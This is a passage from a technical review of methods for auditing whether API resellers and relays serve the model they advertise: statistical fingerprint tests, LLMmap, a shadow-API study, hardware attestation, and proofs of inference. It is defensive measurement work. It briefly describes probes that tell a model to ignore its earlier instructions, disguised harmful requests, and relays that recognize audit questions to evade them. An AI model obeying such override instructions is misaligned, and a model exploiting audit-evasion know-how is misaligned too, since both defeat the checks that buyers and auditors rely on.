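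For each question, Pearson's chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts and gives a p-value $p_j$. The auditor then combines the p-values from the $J$ questions with the Cauchy combination test:

$$T=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\frac12-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}.$$

The tangent grows very quickly as $p_j$ approaches 0, so one revealing question can decide the result. If one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, $T$ is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005. The average of the five p-values is 0.4. This sensitivity to a single question is useful if a relay recognizes some of the questions and sends them to the genuine model.

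Miao and colleagues tried the test on 16 models, which makes 240 pairs of a claimed model and a substitute. The test clearly distinguished the substitutes from the claimed models, even within the Claude, DeepSeek and MiMo families. The hardest pair was Tencent's Hy3 served as GLM-5.3, where the average p-value was still about 0.005. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced.

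In simulations based on the stored answers, the same data could also be used to estimate the share of requests a relay diverted. When half the requests went to an unknown substitute from the list, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200. The simulations assumed that the stored answers described each model perfectly and that the relay diverted every question equally often.

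### Changed settings with unchanged weights

Like the MMD test, this one cannot distinguish a different model from the same model with different settings. Miao and colleagues tested this by changing the configuration of four models without replacing them. They tried up to 26 changes per model and ran 100 audits for each.

Minor changes included a neutral system prompt, a shorter output limit and, for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash only, a slightly different temperature. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits under every minor change tried on it, but some minor changes made GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash fail often. Under moderate changes, such as a request for lowercase or JSON answers, DeepSeek Flash passed 0% to 1% of audits. Some of the large changes, such as an instruction to always choose the first option, dictated the answer, so failures under them are unsurprising. Failures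 under minor changes matter more because an honest host might well make those changes.

A system prompt lowers attribution accuracy by a smaller amount. Parikh's method identified 14 models 98% of the time using 31 questions, each asked twice. Accuracy fell to 89% when the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." and to 86% when it introduced a friendly assistant named Ava.

An auditor may not even know what the reference configuration is. Parikh sent the question "What is today's date?" without a system prompt and compared the number of input tokens billed. He was billed for 12 tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7, because either the developer or OpenRouter had added a long text before the question. Several GPT-5 models gave the correct date although no added tokens were billed, so a normal token count does not rule out hidden context. *API-TAIL* describes another hidden setting,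 a penalty on repeating words that a developer applied at its own endpoint.

Configuration therefore affects one-word answers as genre affects function words. But all these tests start each question in a fresh conversation, which removes another source of drift. In a long dialogue, even a correctly labeled model can pick up another model's habits, an effect that *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) examines.

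### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

The KBF test avoids much of this sensitivity by asking for facts instead of random choices. *KBF* divides facts into three groups. Most models know common facts, so those do not distinguish them. A model's answers about very obscure facts change each time. The third group lies between these extremes, where one model repeats its answer and other models often answer differently. The repeated answer can be wrong, because the test compares the endpoint with the reference, not the truth. A typical question is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, for which GPT-5.4's stored answer is 126°C.

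Four reference models repeated 84% to 93% of their own answers to such borderline questions, while other models matched 44% to 79% of those answers. On common facts, the other models matched 78% to 96% of the reference models' answers. On very obscure facts, the reference models repeated only 39% to 45% of their own answers.

To build a fingerprint, the auditor has the reference model propose facts from specialist topics, asks it about each fact several times at different settings, and keeps only the questions whose answers agree. The auditor usually also drops questions that a small contrast model answers the same way. The auditor then asks the reference model all the remaining questions again and calculates a cautious upper limit $p_0$ on how often it contradicts its stored answers. If a suspect endpoint contradicts $k$ of $n$ stored answers, the p-value is the probability of at least $k$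 contradictions in $n$ trials when each has probability $p_0$.

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, contradicted 4.3% of 681 stored answers. Its upper limit is about 6.4%, and an endpoint fails if it contradicts roughly 8% of the answers. A less consistent model gets a larger allowance. The calculation treats the questions as independent, although the auditor sends them in batches of ten and one disturbance could affect a whole batch.

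In a trial with five models and six deployment setups, including prompts for customer support and medical triage, the KBF test detected all 60 substitutions and flagged none of the 30 honest cases. IRIS missed 12 substitutions and flagged 6 honest cases. The MMD test from the Llama audit flagged 29 of the 30 honest cases because it tests for any change in the answers. One honest model did fail the KBF test, however, when a system prompt asked for approximate answers, and Lu and colleagues found that turning on a Qwen model's thinking often made it fail too.

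The KBF test also flagged none of nine quantized deployments. It therefore suits a buyer who wants to check the exact-model claim but accepts weights at lower precision. It cannot check a promise of 16-bit weights. Its fingerprints also eventually go out of date. After about six months, ten of eleven endpoints still matched their original answers, but GLM-5's contradiction rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

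### How many flagged endpoints are real substitutions

An error rate of 7.3% does not mean that a flagged endpoint is 92.7% likely to be dishonest. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve a substitute, and that the test misses 7.3% of substitutes and flags 7.3% of honest endpoints. It then flags about 46 substitutes and 69 honest endpoints. Only 40% of the flagged endpoints are real substitutions. In general, if $b$ is the share of endpoints that serve a substitute, $w$ the test's power and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

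$$\frac{bw}{bw+(1-b)f}.$$

The table compares the 7.3% error rates with those implied by Bruckner's comparison of hosts, where a threshold that catches 95% of substitutes rejects 29% of honest endpoints.

| Endpoints that serve a substitute | Correct flags, both error rates 7.3% | Correct flags, reference from another host |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 3% |
| 5% | 40% | 15% |
| 25% | 81% | 52% |

A pass is more informative when substitution is rare. In the example with 1,000 endpoints, 884 pass, and about 4 of those serve a substitute.

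The rate of substitution varies by market. *KBF* reports flags for 12 of 42 endpoints on eleven relay platforms, 10 of them for Claude models. Parikh audited 96 endpoints on OpenRouter and found one that was clearly serving another model and two unresolved cases. The same test result is therefore stronger evidence against an obscure relay selling Claude than against an OpenRouter host serving an open model. However, a flag rate can differ from the substitution rate because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases.

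A second flag from the same audit would raise the probability from 40% to about 89% only if the errors were independent. When an honest endpoint fails because of a hidden system prompt or a disabled reasoning mode, that setting will still be there the next day, and the endpoint will fail again for the same reason. The second piece of evidence must therefore come from a test that a change of settings would not affect in the same way.

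Parikh followed up the four mismatched endpoints. One was labelled Kimi K2.5, but its answers resembled those of the older Kimi K2. Its replies contained no reasoning, whereas Kimi K2.5 replies from other hosts always did. When Parikh turned reasoning off at those hosts, three returned usable answers, and these also resembled Kimi K2's. The mismatched endpoint was therefore probably serving Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off, although one-word answers cannot rule out the older model.

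Another endpoint was advertised as Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers were closest to those of Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. When asked its name, it answered Gemma 4 in two of three replies. This is weak evidence, since models can be wrong about their identity. The token counts were stronger evidence, because each model family divides text into tokens in its own way. For three test messages, the endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same as hosts of Gemma 4, while other hosts of Maverick billed 15, 40 and 21. Parikh concluded that the endpoint was serving Gemma 4. The provider replied that it served Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick and did not address the token counts. By October 20, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

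The other two cases remained unresolved. One endpoint sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash matched different models on different days. On Mistral's own API, the model listed as Mistral Small 3.2 answered more like a later release in two of three runs. Both Mistral models split text into tokens the same way, so the billed token counts could not show whether the company had changed the model or only added a prompt.

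## The audit of resold access to GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models

Resellers that hide their suppliers are harder to audit than the hosts on OpenRouter. Most of the models these resellers are known for have private weights, so an auditor cannot run a copy for comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested three of these shadow APIs in depth in a study published in March 2026 and later revised.

### From research code to 24 endpoints

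The team found the services by reading the code behind published research, starting with papers accepted at ICLR and ACL in 2024. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. Their code named an official model but sent the request to a third party's web address. The team searched GitHub for those addresses, found more projects and addresses, and repeated the search until it found nothing new. It identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. This method finds services that researchers use and could miss others that sell mainly to businesses.

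Zhang and colleagues chose three services, which they call A, E and H, because these services were popular and open to the public and sold all three model families under study. Individuals run A and E, and a registered company runs H. Service E draws on more than 54 suppliers and labels some of its endpoints as distilled or reverse-engineered, so the team bought only endpoints that E described as official. The team audited eight models from each service, for a total of 24 endpoints. The results do not extend to the other 14 services.

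Between September and December 2025, the team sent the same questions to these endpoints and to the developers' own APIs. All eight models answered competition mathematics problems (AIME 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The team also gave one model from each family medical exam questions (MedQA), legal questions and disguised requests for harmful content. To check the models' identity, the team used LLMmap and, as a second check, the model equality test from the Llama audit.

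### How LLMmap identifies a model

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents a method designed for security testers who want to know which model runs inside an application. A useful probe gets different answers from different models but similar answers from one model under different system prompts and settings. The researchers selected eight probes from about 50 candidates, one at a time, each time adding the one that raised accuracy most.

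Four of the eight probes ask the model who created it, which model it is, how large its training data is and when that data ends. The other four are a request for bomb-making instructions, two questions about well-known facts, and a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish. Three of the eight also tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which reduces the influence of a hidden system prompt. As in the KBF test, wrong answers can also help distinguish models. For example, Phi-3-mini identifies itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identifies itself as Phi.

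A trained network does the comparison. An existing language model turns each question and its answer into a list of numbers, and a small network combines the eight lists into one signature of 384 numbers. During training, the network learns to give similar signatures to one model under different configurations and dissimilar signatures to different models. The auditor stores a reference signature $v_m$ for every known model $m$ on a list $C$. If the suspect endpoint has the signature $u$, the match is the model with the nearest reference:

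$$\hat m=\arg\min_{m\in C}\lVert u-v_m\rVert.$$

The network trained by Pasquini and colleagues, which compares answers with stored signatures, identified the right model from a list of 42 in 91% of tests under system prompts and settings it had not seen in training. A version that classifies answers directly, without stored signatures, reached 95%. Accuracy was 81% for models that the researchers left out of training and added to the list afterwards. On a further set of new models, most errors confused a model with a related one.

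### What the 24 endpoints matched

Zhang and colleagues trained LLMmap on 60 models, including all eight under audit. The table gives the distance from each official endpoint to its own reference, then the match and distance for each resold endpoint. "Same" means the match was the model advertised.

| Claimed model | Official API | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.0 | GPT-4o (16.7) | Same (19.2) | Qwen2.5-7B (17.4) |
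| GPT-5 | 13.1 | GLM-4-9B (20.9) | GLM-4-9B (23.5) | Same (16.2) |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.6 | Same (18.6) | Same (16.0) | GPT-5 (18.0) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (17.0) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (14.1) | Same (18.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.2 | Same (19.8) | Same (15.4) | Same (17.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.0 | Same (18.0) | Same (17.4) | Same (17.7) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.8 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 (19.8) | Same (21.3) | Gemma 2 9B (23.4) |
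| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 17.0 | DeepSeek-Chat (19.0) | Same (21.2) | DeepSeek-Chat (22.7) |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more (12.5%) matched the advertised model, but their distance from the reference was more than 1.25 times that of the official endpoint.

The strongest evidence of substitution is for the GPT-4o-mini sold by service H, which matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The endpoint also did much worse than the official one on AIME. Tested directly, Qwen2.5-7B solved 3.3% of the AIME problems and the official GPT-4o-mini solved 14.4%, a gap of about three problems out of 30. Their GPQA scores were close, at 42.9% and 44.6%, so a buyer who checked quality with GPQA alone would probably have missed the substitution. Service H charged 9% more than OpenAI.

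The endpoints that services A and H sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without a reasoning phase. Service A's endpoint scored 38.9 points below the official one on AIME, as one might expect if reasoning were off. Service A calls the two products "deepseek-v3.2-thinking" and "deepseek-v3.2", which suggests that they are the same weights run in two modes. The buyer may therefore have received the right weights in the wrong configuration, as with the Kimi K2.5 endpoint that Parikh investigated.

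GPT-5 from services A and E matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, but the two endpoints scored only 2.2 to 7.8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, a mathematics test. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have fallen much further behind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score about as well as the claimed model on standard tests. This is unlikely for AIME, because the small model in their own Qwen experiment scored well below even GPT-4o-mini on it. A more capable model that was missing from the list, or GPT-5 itself with changed settings, would fit the scores better.

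Only four of the eleven mismatches were to another developer's models. Some of the other seven would make little commercial sense as substitutions. GPT-5-mini from service H matched GPT-5, which costs five times as much at OpenAI's prices. Service E charged less than Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet its endpoint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google sells for three times as much per input token and six times as much per output token. E may have had a cheap source of the newer model, or LLMmap may have confused two related models, which is its most common kind of error.

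### Divergence, substitution and deception

The largest drop in quality occurred on endpoints that passed the identity check. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the MedQA questions correctly, but the versions from A, E and H averaged about 37%. All of these versions matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, although A's was one of the three endpoints that lay unusually far from the reference. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. They also mention cut-off inputs and altered prompts as possible causes.

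The three services got 470, 475 and 466 of the 1,273 questions right. These scores are so close that a common cause seems likely, such as a shared supplier or the same default setting. The published counts compare each service only with Google's API, so they cannot be used to tell whether all three missed the same questions.

The revised study separates three conclusions an auditor might draw. *Behavioral divergence* means that an endpoint does not reproduce the official results, whatever the reason. The MedQA scores support this conclusion, as do unstable response times and the model equality test, which found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. The divergence has consequences even if no substitution occurred. Under one attack that disguises harmful requests, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash received a harmfulness score of 0.90 out of 1, compared with about 0.67 for the resold versions, so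 a safety researcher using these services would have underestimated the risk.

The eleven mismatched endpoints count as *evidence consistent with substitution* because each has a fingerprint that matches a specific other model. Zhang and colleagues use the term *deceptive model claim* when a service sells an endpoint under one model's name and its fingerprint matches another, but they add that the term does not establish intent. Every endpoint in the audit was sold under a model's name, so the same eleven meet both definitions, and the fingerprint match is the only evidence for calling them deceptive.

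Fingerprints were also poor predictors of quality. Across the 24 endpoints, a fingerprint mismatch was associated with an extra accuracy loss of only 0.2 points (standard error 7.3). Without the three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints, the estimate rose to 7.7 points and was borderline significant ($p=0.05$).

### When the true model is not on the list

LLMmap always returns the nearest model on its candidate list, even if the real one is absent. The 60 candidates did not include GLM 4.6, gpt-oss-120b, Grok 4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, all of which appear in a ranking, reproduced in the study, of the 20 most-used models on OpenRouter in November 2025.

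A match to another model can be strong evidence that the claimed model was replaced, but weak evidence of which model replaced it. Suppose the GPT-5 from service A was an unlisted model X. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a classifier assigned 82.8% of one unlisted model's answers to a single listed model. If it assigned X's answers to GLM-4-9B as often, and GLM-4-9B's own answers to GLM-4-9B 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio for GLM-4-9B over X would be 0.95/0.828, or about 1.15, so the match would barely favor GLM-4-9B. But if an honest GPT-5 endpoint failed the check only 3% of the time, the same match would be at least 27 times as probable from X as from an honest endpoint.

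Pasquini and colleagues found that rejecting matches beyond a single cut-off distance is unreliable, because typical distances vary from model to model. In the audit, the official GPT-4o-mini was 20.0 from its own reference, farther than service H's version was from Qwen2.5-7B. Instead of using a cut-off, Pasquini's team trained a second classifier on six statistics of a signature's distances to all the references, such as their mean and variance. On ten new models, it judged correctly 82% of the time whether the model was among the references, where guessing would score 50%.

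All eight official endpoints matched their advertised models. This is a weak control because the references came from the same official APIs. An authorized reseller such as Microsoft's Azure would have been a better control because it serves genuine OpenAI models from different machines.

Zhang and colleagues also tested LLMmap on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with substitutes modeled on the patterns they had seen. It wrongly flagged 3% of the honest checks and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one mismatch on average, so random error cannot explain eleven mismatches. But every model in the trial was on the list, and the published design mentions no honest endpoint with altered settings. The 3% therefore doesn't account for the two most plausible innocent or partly innocent explanations for a mismatch, which are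 a hidden configuration and a confusion between related models that appears only under such a configuration.

A relay that recognizes an audit can weaken any test that relies on answers alone.

### Hardware attestation

Cai and colleagues argue for evidence from outside the text because a provider controls most of what an auditor sees. For example, several major providers removed or restricted an API feature after researchers showed how to use it to reconstruct a model's full output probabilities.

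They favor the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter in normal operation. Before serving a model, the processor computes a hash of the software and weights it has loaded, a short string that changes if any part of them changes. The processor signs the hash with a secret key from the chip's manufacturer, and the buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the developer published. This could settle the exact-model claim and much of the configuration claim, since a 4-bit copy or a different program would produce a different hash.

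The answer must also come from the protected area, over an encrypted connection or with its own signature. Otherwise a relay could show the buyer a valid certificate from one machine and send answers from another. The buyer must trust the chip's manufacturer too. Cai and colleagues expect attestation to reduce speed less than cryptographic proofs would, but it needs particular hardware and a provider willing to use it.

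### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. Each answer then comes with a proof that those weights produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that uses a kind of proof called a zkSNARK. The proof is short compared with the computation it certifies, and it keeps the weights secret, so a company could use it for a private model.

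*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) called the overhead of existing systems for proving a model's inference prohibitive and proposed a lighter kind of proof. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles the same number of tokens for that model in about nine seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip.

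That is still expensive next to ordinary service. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these figures:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Proving a request | About 72 times the GPU time of normal service, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
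| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

A buyer might not need a proof of every answer if the provider had to prove answers that the buyer chose at random after receiving them. Any diverted answer would fail its proof, so with a tenth of requests diverted, 29 proofs would expose the provider 95% of the time. For requests of 1,024 tokens, the 29 proofs would take about four and a half minutes to produce on one H100 and total 545 MB. By comparison, the MMD test would need about 25,000 answers under the assumptions used for the Llama audit. The provider would have to store what each proof requires until the buyer had chosen, and a missing proof would have to count as a failure.

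Anthropic describes the work as intermediate progress. The team has machine-checked proofs, written in the proof language Lean, that the protocol is sound. As Pogorelec explains, these do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The commitment also identifies only a set of weights. A buyer could know that these are GPT-5's weights only if OpenAI published the commitment. A relay without the weights would have to get every proof from OpenAI and pass it on.

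### Endpoints of proven identity as ground truth

Attestation and proofs, even if few services adopt them, could show how often text-based audits are wrong in practice. An auditor would run LLMmap or another fingerprint on endpoints whose weights were already proven, without telling the analyst which they were. The share of endpoints that served the claimed weights but failed the audit would be the false-positive rate under real hosts' software, prompts and settings. To measure how often the method detects substitution, the auditor could arrange for some hosts to serve a known substitute under the claimed name. Leaving some of those substitutes off the candidate list would test how the method handles an unknown model.

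The false-positive rate makes a large difference to what the shadow-API audit implies. If $F$ is the share of endpoints flagged, $f$ the false-positive rate and $w$ the power, the estimated share of real substitutions is

$$b=\frac{F-f}{w-f}.$$

With $F=11/24$ and the rates from the controlled trial ($f=0.03$ and $w=0.95$), $b$ is 47%, or about 11 endpoints. Bruckner's comparison of hosts implied a false-positive rate of about 29% at the same power. That figure comes from a different method and different models, but if it applied here, $b$ would be 26%, or about six endpoints. With only 24 endpoints, both estimates would be uncertain even if the error rates were known exactly.

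Proven endpoints would have to vary as much as real services do, because repeated audits of one host would mostly measure that host's quirks. Hosts that volunteer for attestation may also be more careful than others, in which case the false-positive rate measured on them would underestimate the rate for the rest of the market. Dishonest resellers would have no reason to take part, so an auditor planting test cases would have to guess which substitutes they use.

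## How conversation history changes a model's fingerprint

In most audits, each question starts a new conversation, but many buyers use models in long dialogues. A model behind an API usually keeps no memory between requests, so the buyer's software resends the whole conversation every time. Each reply therefore depends on the earlier replies, even if another model wrote them. If those replies influence the model's style, the conversation history can cause fingerprinting errors, just as topic causes errors in tests of human authorship.

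The model behind a conversation can change for ordinary reasons, such as an upgrade or the disclosed fallback from Claude Fable 5 to another Claude model. A dishonest relay also has a financial reason to switch models partway through. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Zailong Tian found that the last four turns of an eight-turn dialogue (a turn is one user message and its reply) accounted for 79% of the input tokens, because each request repeats everything before it. Switching to a cheaper model after the fourth turn would cut the cost by 52% to 61%.

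### Convergence in conversation

People often adopt the style of the person they are talking to, including that person's use of function words. Linguists call this convergence. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, looked for it in 16 versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They took dialogues from everyday conversation, films and radio interviews, and had each model write one speaker's part after the opening turns. They then compared how often the model's reply and the message before it used nine classes of function words, such as pronouns and articles. If the two rates are $a$ and $b$, the match is

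$$1-\frac{|a-b|}{a+b}.$$

A message with 12 pronouns per 100 words and a reply with 8 would have a matching score of 0.8. Averaged over the nine word classes, the models' replies matched the messages better than randomly chosen lines from the same collection did in 44 of 48 comparisons. For one word class, in 56% of comparisons, the models matched significantly better than the people they had replaced. Versions trained to follow instructions, which most APIs sell, generally converged less than versions without that training.

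### Handing a conversation to a second model

Tian tested whether a model also takes on the style of earlier replies by a different model. This is the closest counterpart to swapping the topics of two human authors. Having a second model take over the dialogue separates the effect of who wrote the history from the effect of who wrote the latest reply. When one model writes the whole dialogue, a classifier can do well without distinguishing the two.

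The dialogues began with 200 real requests to chatbots. A small Llama model wrote the later user messages before any of the tested models had answered, so every model received the same user messages. Each model first completed every dialogue alone. In the handoff versions, turns 1 to 4 kept the claimed model's replies, and a substitute model wrote the rest. A later stage added 60 requests about code, mathematics and facts.

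Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played the claimed model. The 11 other models included cheaper ones from the same developers (Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiniMax M3 and seven open models. Tian trained three classifiers to tell 11 of the 13 models apart, using only dialogues that each model had written alone. One classifier used 43 stylometric measures, a second added the frequencies of word and character sequences, and the third was a neural network adapted from a language model. If a classifier gives the claimed model a probability $P$ of having written a reply, the reply's score is the logarithm of the odds:

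$$s=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The audit flagged any reply that scored below a threshold, which about 5% of the claimed model's own replies would also fail. The table shows how often the neural classifier flagged the substitute's reply in turn 5.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Substitute wrote the whole dialogue | After a handoff | After a handoff, with handoffs in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
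| Sonnet | Haiku | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| Sonnet | DeepSeek | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| Sonnet | MiniMax | 97% | 55% | 55% |
| Sol | Luna | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| Sol | DeepSeek | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| Sol | MiniMax | 68% | 45% | 57% |

The neural classifier's detection rate fell much less when Sol had begun the conversation, except with MiniMax, which none of the classifiers had seen in training. The classifier that used word and character sequences did badly after both claimed models. Its detection of DeepSeek fell from 87% to 45% after Sonnet and from 83% to 43% after Sol. Adding handoffs to the training data helped with DeepSeek but only slightly with Haiku, and it didn't help with MiniMax after Sonnet. An auditor who doesn't know which substitute to expect therefore can't rely on retraining.

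Fingerprints also weaken over long conversations without a handoff. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained a network to judge whether two excerpts came from the same agent. In 24-turn conversations between a Qwen model and GPT-4.1 nano, its AUC was 0.880 on the opening three turns and 0.775 on excerpts that went past the sixth turn. A plausible reason is that the two models became more alike as they talked, but the experiment did not test this.

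### What the second model inherits

To find out what causes the shift, Tian changed the first four turns in several ways, kept the next user message the same, and scored the substitute's reply.

| History before the substitute's reply | Effect on the reply's log-odds |
|---|---|
| The claimed model's replies instead of the substitute's own | Rises by 6.5 for the claimed model |
| The same replies, restated by another model | The rise shrinks by 2.7 or 4.3, depending on which model restates them |
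| The same replies, restated by the substitute in its own style (open models) | The rise shrinks by 3.6 |
| The same replies, restated in a third model's style | Rises by 2.0 for the third model |
| The same replies without formatting such as headings and bold type (Haiku and Luna) | The rise shrinks by 4.6 |

A rise of 6.5 is large. It would turn odds of 1,000 to 1 against the claimed model into about 3 to 2 against.

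The fourth row, where replies moved toward a third model that had only reworded the history, is the best evidence that style is the cause. The results in the second and third rows have other possible explanations, because restating the replies also removes some of their content and a model might treat its own wording differently from other text. Neither explains the result in the fourth row. However, the size of that effect is uncertain. Two people, one of them Tian, checked 100 of the restatements, and their judgments imply that 6% to 18% of all restatements lost important content. Leaving out the shortest restatements reduced the effect in the fourth row from 2.0 to 1.1.

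Tian attempted a more direct test by having two open models rewrite each earlier reply in the style of either the claimed model or the substitute, with three sample passages as a guide. The two rewritten versions differed by at most 1.5 in log-odds, compared with 15 to 24 for the original replies, so Tian did not run the planned comparison.

Copying does not explain the shift. Only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies occurred in the history, and masking them made no difference. The shift was still present six turns after the handoff, and a smaller one appeared even when the user moved on to an unrelated task. A classifier given only the substitute's reply identified which of ten models had written the history 30% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

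This influence affects some models more than others. When the closed models Sonnet and Sol continued conversations begun by an open model, Sonnet moved toward the first model by 4.0 and Sol by only 0.2. Open models moved by 6.8 to 12.9. The sum of two numbers, one for how strongly the first model influences others and one for how easily the second is influenced, explained 62% of the variation in the neural scores.

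Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found a similar pattern in answer quality. They paired nine models in every combination, with one model writing the early turns and the other writing only the last. They then compared the 72 mixed pairs with the second model working alone. The score changed significantly in 16 pairs on one benchmark and 18 on another, where chance would produce about four on each. GPT-5 nano followed instructions 13 percentage points more often after Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the early turns. The same kind of sum explained 70% and 74% of the variation on the two benchmarks. A buyer who judges the served model by its quality late in a conversation may therefore be measuring the effect of the history.

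Agents that work over several sessions inherit habits too. In a shopping task in Choi, Hwang and colleagues' *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned budgets and checked its work more often than the 4B version, but after receiving the 4B model's history, it did both about as rarely as that model. Summarizing the history before the switch reduced this effect, which fits Tian's finding that the wording of the history matters as well as its content.

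### Honest models that fail the audit

A model's own earlier replies also affect what it writes next. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed completed conversations with the same user messages but replaced earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Among 237 conversations that had gone badly, 64% contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the final answer. Some of that gain came from generating new replies, but in a smaller control experiment the edits helped more than regeneration alone. In a long conversation, an endpoint that serves the advertised model may therefore produce outputs that differ from the reference an auditor collected in new conversations.

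Tian measured this error with random-number questions like those in the IRIS test by Zhang and colleagues. Each of nine models answered them in fresh conversations, which set the threshold, and again after four turns of its own dialogue. The questions caught every substitute, with or without a handoff, so another model's history gave no camouflage. But they also flagged honest models:

| Honest model | Flagged after its own long history |
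|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% |
| MiniMax M3 | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24% |
| The other four | At most 15% |

Conversation history changed the random choices themselves. When Gemma had to name a random digit, it chose 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. An honest Gemma endpoint always fails the test in long conversations, so a flag is no evidence of substitution. An honest Sonnet endpoint is flagged 28% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.28, or about 3.6, if every substitute is flagged. If 5% of Sonnet endpoints served a substitute, only 16% of the flagged ones would be real substitutions.

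The model equality test from the Llama audit did even worse. When only the reference came from fresh conversations, it rejected each of the nine honest models in 55% to 100% of repetitions. When both samples came from fresh conversations, it rejected them in 1% to 11%. The answers did differ, since a question after a long dialogue is a different input from the same question alone, but comparing them with a fresh reference made that difference count against the model. LLMmap's questions flagged honest models 35% to 100% of the time, partly because the answers began to refer to the conversation.

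Answers to questions about borderline facts drifted less. Tian rebuilt a reduced version of the *KBF* test, whose decision rule allows for the reference model's inconsistency. With that rule, the test flagged 3% of honest sessions and 97% of substitutes after a handoff. With a threshold set only on fresh conversations, the share of honest sessions flagged rose to 25% for Gemma and 11% for Qwen3. These results cover only two claimed models, because a third model produced only six facts stable enough to use.

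Other differences in context cause the same kind of error. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, gave five small open models three different system messages without changing the weights. The model equality test wrongly rejected 10 of the 15 combinations, and the rank test by Zhu and colleagues rejected 8. Even a system message containing a single space made three models fail the equality test. The AgentProv test, which uses a model's choices among equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, wrongly rejected only one combination. Nobody has shown that these choices stay stable through a long history, and they may not, since the agents in the study by Choi and colleagues also adopted tool-use habits.

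### References that share the history

An auditor can avoid the mismatch by giving the reference model the same conversation. Tian's test, LINEUP, sends the relay's full history and latest user message to the official model $m$ times. It then ranks the relay's reply among the $m$ official answers, using a score such as the classifier's log-odds. If $L$ official answers score lower than the relay's reply and $T$ score the same, the result for that turn is

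$$u=\frac{L+V(T+1)}{m+1},$$

where $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A small $u$ means that the reply looks less like the claimed model than the official answers do.

Suppose that four official answers score 4.1, 3.0, 2.2 and 1.4, and the relay's reply scores 0.6. No official answer scores lower and none ties, so $u=V/5$. If $V$ is 0.6, $u$ is 0.12. A reply that scored 2.5 would score higher than two official answers, so $u$ would lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

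If the relay is honest, the five answers are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The relay's reply is then equally likely to have any of the five ranks, and the random number makes $u$ uniform between 0 and 1. The test therefore wrongly rejects an honest reply 5% of the time at the 5% level. This holds for any score, although a poor one will miss more substitutes.

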